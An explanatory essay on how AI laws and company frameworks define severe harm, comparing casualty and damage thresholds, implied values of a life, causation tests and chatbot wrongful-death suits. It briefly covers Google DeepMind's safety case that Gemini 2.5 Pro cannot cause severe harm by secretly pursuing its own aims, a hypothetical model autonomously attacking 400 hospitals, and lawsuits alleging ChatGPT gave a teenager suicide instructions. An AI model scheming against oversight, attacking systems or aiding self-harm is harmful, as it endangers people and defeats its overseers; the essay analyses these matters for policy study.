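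In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model at that level. OpenAI said that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is a clear description of an ability that other experts could test. Whether Astra makes $200 billion of damage likely also depends on who gets access and how well the targets defend themselves.

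An AI model's capabilities are already hard to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Having to estimate deaths as well would add a second uncertain judgment, which supports Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

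Some harms are severe enough but get no capability threshold. OpenAI fully tracks an ability only if the resulting harm is also plausible, measurable, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It based these criteria partly on Meta's framework. A nuclear explosion in a city would easily exceed the casualty figure, but OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats only as a research subject, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. OpenAI doesn't track mass manipulation as a category either, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle it through its terms of service and monitoring.

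### A review that had to supply its own definition

Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers praised its openness but found that it never defined "severe harm" or explained why it offered no assurance about lesser harms. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that nobody can check a safety claim without knowing which harms it rules out.

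The reviewers accepted that society has no agreed definition, but thought this made it the company's job to state one. For their own purposes they drew on existing literature and settled on losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, arising from a single incident. The dollar figure and the lower number of deaths match New York's RAISE Act as passed in June 2025. The range leaves some doubt about where severe harm starts. If it starts at 100 deaths, the definition compares with the others as follows, counting only the amount of harm and ignoring the pathways that California also requires:

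| Incident | California's figures | The reviewers' definition | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen release: 60 dead | yes | no | no |
| Chemical release: 20 dead, 800 seriously injured | yes | no | no |
| Cyberattack: 3 dead, $4 billion in property damage | yes | yes | no |
| Software failure: $300 billion in lost business, no property damage | doubtful | yes | yes |
| Outbreak: 3,000 dead | yes | yes | yes |

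The threshold chosen for severe harm can decide whether a claim in a safety case is true. Google DeepMind's researchers claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. The external review cites two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike outage disproves the claim if severe harm starts at $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss falls short even of the reviewers' definition, and on these figures neither accident comes close to the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition. Without a definition, Google DeepMind could answer any such example by saying that it meant something worse.

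The gap matters less if the safety case was only a research exercise, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used it in its release decision. But safety cases are becoming part of such decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed them among the company's new safety processes. A company with two definitions of severe harm would need to say which one each safety case uses.

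### Which figure binds a company in California?

SB 53's definition governs the duties that the Act creates, so a developer can't narrow them by adopting a higher threshold. A chemical release that killed 300 people would fall below the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the Act covers such a risk when its other conditions are met. If OpenAI had published only that framework, the state could have argued that it was incomplete.

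OpenAI avoids this by naming the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the Act. But the framework's figure of 50 covers only deaths, while the Act's also includes serious injuries. The omission is probably shorthand, since OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as the Act defines them.

Having two documents matters more for the promises they contain. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent promise, but it rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. SB 53's fines for breaking a published framework probably don't cover promises made only in the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, though Stelling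 and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The state could argue otherwise, because OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices. The law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might also apply to the Preparedness Framework.

SB 53 stops companies from quietly abandoning the transparency practices it requires, such as publishing a framework. Anthropic has argued that it does the same for companies' safety commitments, but this is much less true of commitments that appear only in a voluntary policy. The threat of fines also gives companies a reason to put their most demanding promises in a voluntary policy.

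Even the legal documents would be difficult to enforce. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. When legislators narrowed the bill, they also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. This removed a possible standard for judging capabilities. The Act therefore fixes the amount of harm but leaves each company to decide which abilities could cause it. Two developers can adopt the same 50-person figure, set very different capability thresholds, and both comply.

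## How many dollars do the thresholds set against a life?

Dividing a rule's damage figure by its casualty figure gives an implied exchange rate in dollars per person. For SB 53, $1 billion divided by 50 people is $20 million per person. No legislature or company has stated such a rate, and it may not mean much, but it quickly shows how differently the rules balance people against property.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the equivalent of $100 million per person if "thousands" means 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. If "thousands" means 5,000 people, the same sum gives $40 million per person, so this estimate is much rougher than the ones for the state laws.

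A research scale sets far fewer dollars against a life. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a five-level severity scale, with examples of each level in ten areas of harm. The "severe" level begins where the level below it ends, at 99 casualties and $100 million in financial loss. The "catastrophic" level begins above one million deaths or at $100 billion.

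The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published figures. The final column shows how many people the $4 billion of damage in the invented cyberattack would equal at each rate.

| Rule or scale | People | Money | Implied dollars per person | People equal to $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE as amended | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | 200 |
| RAISE as passed in June 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | 400 |
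| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 50 (deaths only) | $1 billion | $20 million | 200 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2,000 (assumed) | $200 billion (assumed) | $100 million | 40 |
| Saeri and colleagues, start of "severe" | 100 | $100 million | $1 million | 4,000 |
| Saeri and colleagues, start of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | 40,000 |

The highest rate is a thousand times the lowest, so the ranking of incidents can depend on which row is used. At SB 53's rate, the cyberattack is much worse than the pathogen release that killed 60 people. At the Preparedness Framework's rate, the cyberattack's damage is equivalent to 40 people. Adding its 3 deaths brings the total to 43, so the pathogen release is worse.

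On the expert scale, the implied dollar value of a death varies even within one level. "Severe" covers a ten-thousandfold range of deaths, from about 100 to one million, but only a hundredfold range of financial losses, from $100 million to $10 billion. The implied rate therefore falls from $1 million per death at the bottom of the level to $10,000 at the top. In a pilot version, "catastrophic" losses began at $10 billion. The researchers raised this to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. That reason is unrelated to the value of a life, but the change multiplied the implied rate at that level by ten. It also left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion outside any level.

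### How governments value a small risk of death

Government economists use an explicit figure, the value of a statistical life (VSL), when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it would prevent. They derive it from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying.

Suppose a hazard gives each of 100,000 people an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. If each would pay $142 to remove it, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the payment divided by the reduction in risk, or $142 ÷ 0.00001 = $14.2 million. It reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not what they would pay to save a particular person or accept in exchange for dying.

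Economists can infer the $142 from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death and pays $1,420 more, workers who take the riskier job are accepting $142 for each extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Economists can also survey people about what they would pay to lower their risk of death. Agencies often lack the means to run new studies for each policy, so they commonly reuse existing estimates. OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* describes how to derive a figure for policy by pooling such studies.

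The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used about $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*, a press article hostile to the Trump administration. In its guidelines for economic analyses, EPA (2024) warned that the studies it relies on are old and may not reflect current preferences about risk and income.

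Agencies test alternative values because these figures are uncertain. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* set a central value of $9.1 million and required analysts to test $5.2 million and $12.9 million as well. The same proportions would give a range of about $8.1 million to $20.1 million today. The rates implied by SB 53, both versions of the RAISE Act and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework all fall within that range, though the highest, $20 million, is just below the upper limit.

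That agreement is probably a coincidence. Nothing in Senator Wiener's office's account of how it chose 50 people suggests that anyone consulted a VSL, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. The rates implied by the Preparedness Framework and the expert scale are far outside the range. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework pairs $200 billion with what could be as few as 2,000 deaths, but at the Transportation Department's value that sum is equivalent to about 14,000. The expert scale puts $100 billion, equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, at the same level as a million deaths.

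A VSL is also of limited use for catastrophes because it describes small risks spread over many people. Most people could not pay $14.2 million to escape certain death. People may also care more about 60 deaths in one attack than about 60 deaths in scattered accidents. And because a VSL rises with income, it would normally be lower in a poorer country. Counting deaths avoids this last problem because every death has equal weight, wherever it occurs.

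### Do the implied rates mean anything?

SB 53 applies its numerical thresholds for casualties and property damage separately, without adding the two harms together. An attack on hospital computers that killed 40 people and did $900 million of property damage would therefore meet neither threshold. If the legislature had really valued each person at $20 million, the deaths would have been equivalent to $800 million of damage, and the attack's total of $1.7 billion would have been well over the damage threshold.

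The thresholds also set no consistent exchange rate for small changes in harm. Such a rate would be the amount of extra damage that offsets one fewer death. An attack that kills 51 people and does no damage meets the threshold. If doctors had saved one of those people, the attack would fall below it, and it would take more than $1 billion of damage to bring it back. The invented cyberattack, which did $4 billion of damage and killed 3, stays above the threshold with one death more or fewer. The damage needed to offset one fewer death is therefore more than $1 billion in the first case and zero in the second, rather than $20 million in both.

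No legislator claimed that 50 deaths were as bad as $1 billion in damage, and a rule that either one can trigger doesn't require anyone to believe it.

Still, the two figures determine which events are treated alike. A large developer has to plan for a foreseeable weapon attack that would kill 51 people and do no damage, and it has the same duty if the attack would injure nobody and do slightly more than $1 billion of damage. Changing only one figure changes the balance between them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes one such change, New York's switch to California's definition. A chemical weapon attack that killed 75 people and did no damage would have fallen below the original casualty figure but exceeds the new one. The damage figure still covers the same purely financial losses, except a loss of exactly $1 billion. The implied rate therefore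 doubled from $10 million to $20 million, which shows that New York became stricter about casualties relative to damage but not what it thinks a life is worth.

A threshold written for a transparency law can also become part of a method for comparing amounts of harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies state their limits for cyber and biological misuse in terms of expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They cite SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Department of Transportation as sources for a benchmark against which to judge the harm that AI adds.

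Converting such amounts into people would be a mistake. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That $500 billion is equivalent to 25,000 people a year at SB 53's rate, 5,000 at the Preparedness Framework's rate, and 5 million at the rate set by the start of the expert scale's "catastrophic" level. Anterola and colleagues warn that the estimate isn't comparable with SB 53's threshold even before conversion, because it is a yearly total that includes spending on defence, while SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident.

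The expert scale gives the strongest reason to take the rates seriously. A "catastrophic" harm scores 5 out of 5 whether it is a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, and the researchers average these scores to rank risks. The averages therefore treat the two harms as equal, whereas California's thresholds involve no such calculation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their examples at each level may not be equally bad, and call for a separate study to establish an agreed severity scale.

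### A rule that adds

A legislature that wanted to cover the hospital attack could use an additive index:

index = (people killed or seriously injured ÷ 50) + (property damage ÷ $1 billion)

Any incident with an index above 1 would qualify. The hospital attack would qualify with 1.7, the sum of 0.8 for its deaths and 0.9 for its damage. Every incident that meets the either-or threshold would still qualify, since adding a second harm can't lower the score. But the either-or rule can exclude an incident with an index as high as 2, the score for exactly 50 people and exactly $1 billion in damage.

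The additive rule would also include some incidents where both harms are only moderate, such as one with 30 deaths and $500 million of damage. A compromise is to square the two parts, add the squares and take the square root. This gives extra weight to the larger harm, so two moderate harms are less likely to reach the threshold together. Using higher powers and the matching roots brings the result closer to the larger part alone, which is what the either-or rule uses.

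| Incident | Either-or (larger part) | Additive | Square root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen release: 60 dead | 1.2, covered | 1.2, covered | 1.2, covered |
| Cyberattack: 3 dead, $4 billion | 4.0, covered | 4.06, covered | 4.0, covered |
| Hospital attack: 40 dead, $900 million | 0.9, not covered | 1.7, covered | 1.2, covered |
| Smaller attack: 30 dead, $500 million | 0.6, not covered | 1.1, covered | 0.78, not covered |
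| Influence campaign: no deaths or damage | 0, not covered | 0, not covered | 0, not covered |

An additive rule would require the legislature to defend the dollar value it puts on a life. Suppose it used the Transportation Department's $14.2 million instead of $20 million and covered any event with more than $1 billion in total harm. The hospital attack would qualify at about $1.47 billion. The pathogen release would not, because its 60 deaths would come to $852 million. A release with no other damage would have to kill 71 people to qualify, or 86 at the EPA's $11.7 million. A senator who proposed this rule would have to explain to voters why the official value of a life excluded an attack that killed 60 people. Counting deaths and dollars separately avoids that argument.

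An either-or rule also saves work, because a developer that foresees 60 deaths doesn't have to estimate the damage in dollars. An additive rule requires both estimates when an incident is near the threshold. In a transparency law, the gap for mixed incidents probably does little harm, since a company that prepares for an attack on hospitals is unlikely to consider only a version that kills 40 people. The gap would have mattered more under the original RAISE Act, which could have blocked a model's release.

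Any index would also show how the laws treat injuries. SB 53 gives a death and a serious injury the same weight, so its implied rate is $20 million for either. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious injury were a tenth as bad as a death. A chemical release that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200 would then count as 40 people instead of 220 and fall below the casualty threshold. Equal weights have a practical advantage, because nobody knows in the first days after an attack which of the injured will survive, but they are much harder to defend as a judgment about how bad the two outcomes are.

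The laws' damage figure is also fixed, so it equates to fewer deaths as the VSL rises. The Transportation Department raises its VSL with real incomes as well as prices, so the equivalent number of deaths falls faster than it would from inflation alone. The department's VSL rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, or about 3.5% a year. If that growth continued, the VSL would reach $20 million around 2035, and $1 billion of damage would equate to about 50 deaths, down from about 70 in 2025.

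### Can deaths and dollars share a scale?

Philosophers have disputed whether any such rate could be correct. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. This is a stronger claim than saying they lack a common scale, because it means they can't be ranked even by judgment. His test is to improve one option slightly. If the two had been equally good, the improved one would now be better than the other, so if it isn't, they weren't equal.

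The test can be applied to someone who thinks neither 50 deaths nor a $1 billion loss is worse than the other. If a loss of $1.01 billion still doesn't seem worse than the deaths, the two were not equal at $1 billion, and dividing the loss by the number of deaths doesn't give a real price for a life. Raz could accept an either-or threshold, since it requires judging only whether each harm is bad enough to be covered. An additive index would make no sense to him when the harms really are incommensurable.

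Elizabeth Anderson objects to pricing lives on other grounds. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that people value things in different ways, and that it is wrong to value people, whom we owe respect, as we value commodities, which we use and exchange. She also doubts that wages reveal what workers think their lives are worth. A miner who takes a dangerous job to feed a family may see it as a duty or as the only choice available, and may support strict safety laws as a citizen. Anderson thinks the public should set such limits by debating the reasons for them. She would probably prefer separate counts to a total in dollars, but the officials' explanation that they "had to pick a number" is far from the kind of debate she wants.

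Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling apply the argument to regulation in *Priceless* (2004). They object that a VSL prices the risk of death rather than the lives lost, and that whatever analysts can't price tends to drop out of the calculation, however important it is. They would rather officials consider costs and benefits together, each in its own units, and make an overall judgment. An either-or threshold keeps deaths in their own unit, but the influence campaign still scores zero, so the omission they object to remains.

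Defenders of the VSL reply that it was never meant as the price of a person, and EPA has proposed calling it the "value of mortality risk" instead. In *Valuing Life* (2014), Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, argues that a rule making people pay $500 to remove a small risk leaves them worse off, by their own judgment, if they would pay only $142. He concedes that the argument is weaker when somebody else pays. This is usually the case with AI, since the people a pathogen might kill don't pay directly for a developer's safeguards.

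The economist Kip Viscusi is more concerned that companies spend too little on safety. In *Pricing Lives* (2018), he argues that they have undervalued it by pricing deaths at what they expected to pay in court, and that using the VSL would make them spend more. He and Sunstein could both accept an either-or threshold for choosing which risks to study, but neither would think it enough for deciding how much to spend on protection.

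In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the lives saved by limits on fine particles and ozone, two of the deadliest air pollutants, and looked only at what the limits would cost companies, as The Daily Beast reported. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a reply by economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, calls the VSL the best method for putting a money value on lower mortality. It adds that uncertainty has always been part of regulatory analysis and is no reason to leave the benefits out. According to the institute, fewer deaths from these two pollutants have provided most of the benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades.

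This is awkward for critics of pricing deaths, because an unpriced death ended up with no weight against a priced cost. But it also suggests a better defence of the either-or threshold than any implied dollar rate. SB 53 gives deaths their own trigger, so they count without being converted into dollars, and a low estimate of property damage can't cancel them. The British Treasury has kept the conventional approach. Cost-benefit analysis remains the basis of the 2026 Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, according to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*.

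Even if a company counts deaths and dollars separately, it has to weigh one against the other when it sets a budget. Suppose a safeguard costing $5 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a 60-death release from 1% to 0.5%, preventing 0.3 expected deaths a year. At the Transportation Department's value of a life, that reduction is worth about $4.3 million, so the safeguard fails a simple cost-benefit test. At the $20 million per life implied by SB 53, it is worth $6 million, so the safeguard passes. A company that used the statute's ratio to justify the purchase might be making a good decision, but the legislature never set $20 million as the value of a life.

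## When does a death or a loss count as caused by an AI model?

Comparing deaths with dollars first requires deciding which deaths and losses to count. In the hypothetical pathogen release, 60 people die, but people grew and released the pathogen, using equipment, money and training that did not come from the model. Whether the release meets California's threshold depends on how much the model must have contributed to a death for that death to count, and on which deaths belong to the same incident.

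### Three tests of causation

Under the but-for test, a court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian would have been unhurt had the driver stopped. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway.

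Under the substantial-factor test, a court asks whether the conduct played a real part in the harm, even if other causes did too, so both fire-starters are responsible. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that California uses this test for negligence, citing the state supreme court's 1991 decision in *Mitchell v. Gonzales*. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. The test usually gives the same result as the but-for test.

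British courts also use a test of material contribution. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed lung disease after breathing silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. The House of Lords held the employer liable because that source had contributed more than a negligible amount of dust. The worker did not have to prove that he would have stayed healthy without it.

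SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" resembles the British test, but British cases don't bind California courts. A California judge might read the phrase to mean the same thing as "substantial factor."

### Sixty deaths, twelve or none

Suppose a group has a 20% chance of carrying out a release that kills 60 people, a model's help raises the chance to 25%, and the attack succeeds. Out of 100 such groups, 20 would succeed without the model and 25 with it. Five of the 25 successful attacks therefore owe their success to the model. Epidemiologists call this proportion the attributable fraction, and use it to estimate, for example, how many lung cancers among smokers are due to smoking:

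attributable fraction = (25% − 20%) ÷ 25% = 20%

Twenty percent of 60 deaths is 12, far below the threshold.

The figure of 12 is an average over many successful attacks. In any one of them, either all 60 deaths depended on the model or none did. The formula is correct only if the model never causes an attempt to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose that in 100 attempts, the model's help made eight succeed that would have failed and three fail that would have succeeded. The success rate would still rise from 20% to 25%, but eight of the 25 successes would depend on the model, for an average of about 19 deaths per successful attack.

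A strict but-for test attributes none of the harm to the model. Plaintiffs in civil cases usually have to show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's conduct, and there is only a 20% chance that this attack would have failed without the model. California courts reason this way about medical negligence. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a state appeals court held that negligent treatment is not the legal cause of a death if the patient would probably have died even with proper care.

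| Way of counting | Deaths counted | More than 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Material contribution to each death | 60 | yes |
| Attributable fraction | 12 | no |
| But-for cause, more likely than not | 0 | no |

SB 53's wording favours counting all 60 deaths. A developer's work must "materially contribute to the death of" more than 50 people, so the threshold counts the people who die, and the same help contributed to all 60 deaths. The definition covers probability separately, in the words "foreseeable and material risk". A developer assessing this threat in advance would ask whether the added risk is material and, separately, whether more than 50 people could die. Scaling down the number of deaths as well would discount for the same uncertainty twice.

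The fractional reading would also exclude some very dangerous models. If the group already had a 20% chance of carrying out a 60-death attack, even a model that made success certain would have an attributable fraction of only 80%, or 48 deaths, which is below the threshold.

A developer's best reply is that "materially" has to exclude some contributions. Raising the chance from 20% to 20.1% would hardly seem material, and the Act sets no threshold between that 0.1-point increase and one of five points. But this argument is only about whether the model's contribution qualifies, so either all 60 deaths count or none do.

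Courts have had few chances to settle this. The Act's penalties are not for deaths, and only the attorney general can sue to collect those penalties. When Senator Wiener announced the July 2025 draft, he ended one message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). People who sue over deaths therefore rely on ordinary injury law, and judges can decide their cases without interpreting SB 53. The Act also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't easily learn how developers read the phrase. A court might eventually interpret it in a case where an employee claims retaliation for reporting a catastrophic risk.

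### When a person carries out the attack

New York's legislators dealt with human attackers directly in the RAISE Act as they passed it in June 2025. The harm had to be "caused or materially enabled" by a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. "Enabled" arguably asks for more than "contribute", since a person can contribute to something that would have been possible anyway. If a human attacker inflicted the harm, the New York State Senate's text added three conditions:

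- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The five-point rise might satisfy the substantial-factor condition, although a court could apply the but-for reasoning from *Bromme* and find that it does not. The condition on prevention is easier to meet if the model could have refused to answer. Foreseeability is the hardest condition to meet. Developers test for biological misuse because they can foresee it, but they could argue that no particular attack is a "probable" consequence of releasing a model that millions of people use for other things. A strict reading of that condition could have excluded most of the weapon attacks that the act was meant to cover.

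The act also preserved a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible. New York's legislators dropped the three conditions when they adopted California's definition. SB 53 has no special rule for human attackers, and its weapons pathway always involves a human attacker because "assistance" must be given to somebody.

### What the exclusions do to the count

SB 53's exclusion for public information works like a limited but-for test, because it depends on what the attackers could have found elsewhere. Suppose three of the five added points came from a protocol that is also on a public website, and two from the model's advice on why the group's cultures kept dying. The number of deaths would still be 60, but only the advice would remain relevant, and the developer would have to decide whether a rise of two points is material.

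The alternative source must be something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's would have given the same answer. Under a strict but-for test, both companies could make that excuse, like the people who lit the two fires, and neither would be responsible.

The exclusion for combinations with other software is redundant, but it suggests how the legislature thought about mixed causes. The legislature considered harm that a model and other software cause together, and it excluded only cases where the model's part was immaterial. It didn't tell developers to count only a share of the harm in other cases. Under the exclusion, if a criminal's agent program used a frontier model only to translate a ransom note, and older malware did all the damage, the developer could disregard the harm.

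### Is an attack on 400 hospitals one incident?

Suppose a model, acting without meaningful human oversight, attacks 400 hospitals. Each hospital loses $4 million of property, and 80 patients die in all, with no more than two deaths at any hospital. The campaign exceeds both of SB 53's figures if it counts as a single incident, with 80 deaths and $1.6 billion in losses, but if each hospital counts as a separate incident, every incident falls far below both figures.

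The Act does not define "single incident". The July 2025 draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, included the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which would clearly have covered all 400 attacks. Legislators later deleted those words, and courts often infer from such a deletion that legislators meant to narrow the bill. This counts against adding up attacks connected only by a common plan, but it doesn't settle what counts as a single incident.

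Insurers face a similar problem because their policies often set a limit or a deductible for each "occurrence". Many American courts count by cause, so losses from one continuing cause are one occurrence no matter how many people suffer them. Another approach counts each injury or loss separately. New York courts generally count unfortunate events, and decide whether losses belong to the same event by considering how close they were in time and place and whether one chain of causes connects them.

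The 2001 attack on the World Trade Center shows how much the wording of a definition matters. Two airliners hit the towers about 17 minutes apart. The leaseholder, Larry Silverstein, had about $3.5 billion of insurance per occurrence and claimed for two occurrences. Some of his insurers had agreed to a definition that grouped all losses from "one series of similar causes", so for them the attack counted as one. A jury later found two occurrences for a group of insurers whose contracts had no such definition.

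In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), a California appeals court accepted that hundreds of fuel thefts could be one occurrence if they belonged to a single organised scheme. In 2007, New York's highest court instead treated each person's exposure to General Electric's asbestos-insulated turbines as a separate occurrence, although the company wanted to group the claims.

These decisions are only rough guides to SB 53. The judges were interpreting contracts, and the same policyholder may want one occurrence when a deductible is at stake and two when a limit is. The legislature also chose a different word. Still, the considerations that insurers and judges use help to sort three versions of the hospital attack:

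| How the model attacks | One incident? |
|---|---|
| It corrupts one software update, which reaches all 400 hospitals overnight | very probably |
| It uses one flaw to break into the hospitals one by one over three weeks | open to argument |
| It uses different flaws over six months and demands a separate ransom each time | probably not |

The overnight version resembles NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukrainian accounting software in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. Most people would call that one attack, even though it hit thousands of organisations. In the three-week version, a developer could point to 400 separate break-ins, while the state could reply that one model used one method for one purpose. The patients are just as badly off in all three versions, so the requirement for a single incident is hard to defend as a measure of the harm's severity. The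 requirement does prevent unrelated crimes from being counted together as a catastrophe merely because they all involved the same popular model.

### Several models, late deaths and indirect losses

An attacker may use one company's model to choose a pathogen, another's to plan the laboratory work and a third's to find mistakes. If the release kills 60 people and each model made a material contribution, all 60 deaths count for each company. Dividing the deaths equally would give each company 20, which is below the threshold, so the law would not cover a release if the attacker had split their questions among several companies' models.

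Courts already accept that several companies can contribute to one injury. In June 2026, a California judge left in place a jury verdict holding both Meta and YouTube liable for harm to the same child, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Full counting can inflate totals, however, when the results are added together. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly, anonymised summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. If three developers report the same release and the office doesn't match the reports, its summary could count 60 deaths as 180.

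SB 53 sets no limit on how long after an incident a death can occur and still count. American road-safety statistics count a death only if it occurs within 30 days of the crash. The lack of a limit usually matters little, because most victims who die months after an attack were already counted as seriously injured. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it and can amend the report later.

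Deaths from diseases that take years to appear are harder to attribute. Suppose a radiological device exposes 100,000 people, about 20,000 of whom would have died of cancer anyway, and the radiation causes another 100 cancer deaths over 40 years. The chance that the device caused any given one of the 20,100 cancer deaths is about 0.5%, so a case-by-case but-for test would find no victims. The epidemiologist's method is the only practical way to count here. It also fits the statute better than it did in the pathogen release, because the device would kill about 100 people who would otherwise have escaped cancer, even if nobody could identify them. A developer can foresee more than 50 deaths without knowing who will die.

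Indirect losses raise two separate issues, whether the loss arises from the incident and whether it is a kind of loss that counts. If a cyberattack cuts a city's power, the food that spoils in warehouse freezers is damaged property, and the outage plainly caused the damage. Factory workers sent home without pay also lose income because of the outage, but lost wages, like lost sales, probably don't count as property. The July draft's wording on money left somewhat more room to argue for counting them.

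The restriction to property doesn't apply to indirect deaths. If a patient dies because the outage disabled a ventilator, the death counts if the attack materially contributed to it. The case is weaker if the hospital had let its backup generator fail years earlier, but more than one cause can materially contribute to a death, so the hospital's neglect would not by itself exclude it.

### Deaths that come one at a time

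Lawsuits over chatbots show how hard it is to establish that one caused a particular death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him detailed instructions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI replied in November that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he used it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also blamed his "misuse" of the product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

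OpenAI's point about Adam's history is a but-for argument that ChatGPT was not the cause if he would probably have died without it. Its point about misuse can also be an argument about shares of blame. A California jury could find that ChatGPT was a substantial factor and still assign part of the fault to others, which would reduce the damages but still leave one whole death to count. Courts divide damages after settling causation, and SB 53, which awards no damages, has no comparable step.

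Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His parents say he had no mental illness and that police named his long philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). If the evidence supports them, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that he would have died anyway. But the police finding comes from the family's account, and a court may not treat a contributing factor in an investigation as a substantial factor.

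Two deaths in the same incident can need separate findings on causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and both estates sued OpenAI. His estate's complaint claims that the deaths would not have happened but for his "relationship" with ChatGPT. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let that suit continue alongside the state case over Adams's death. He wrote that whether ChatGPT caused her death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling did not decide what caused either death.

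An earlier case also ended without a ruling on causation. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a wrongful-death claim against Character Technologies, another chatbot maker, to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

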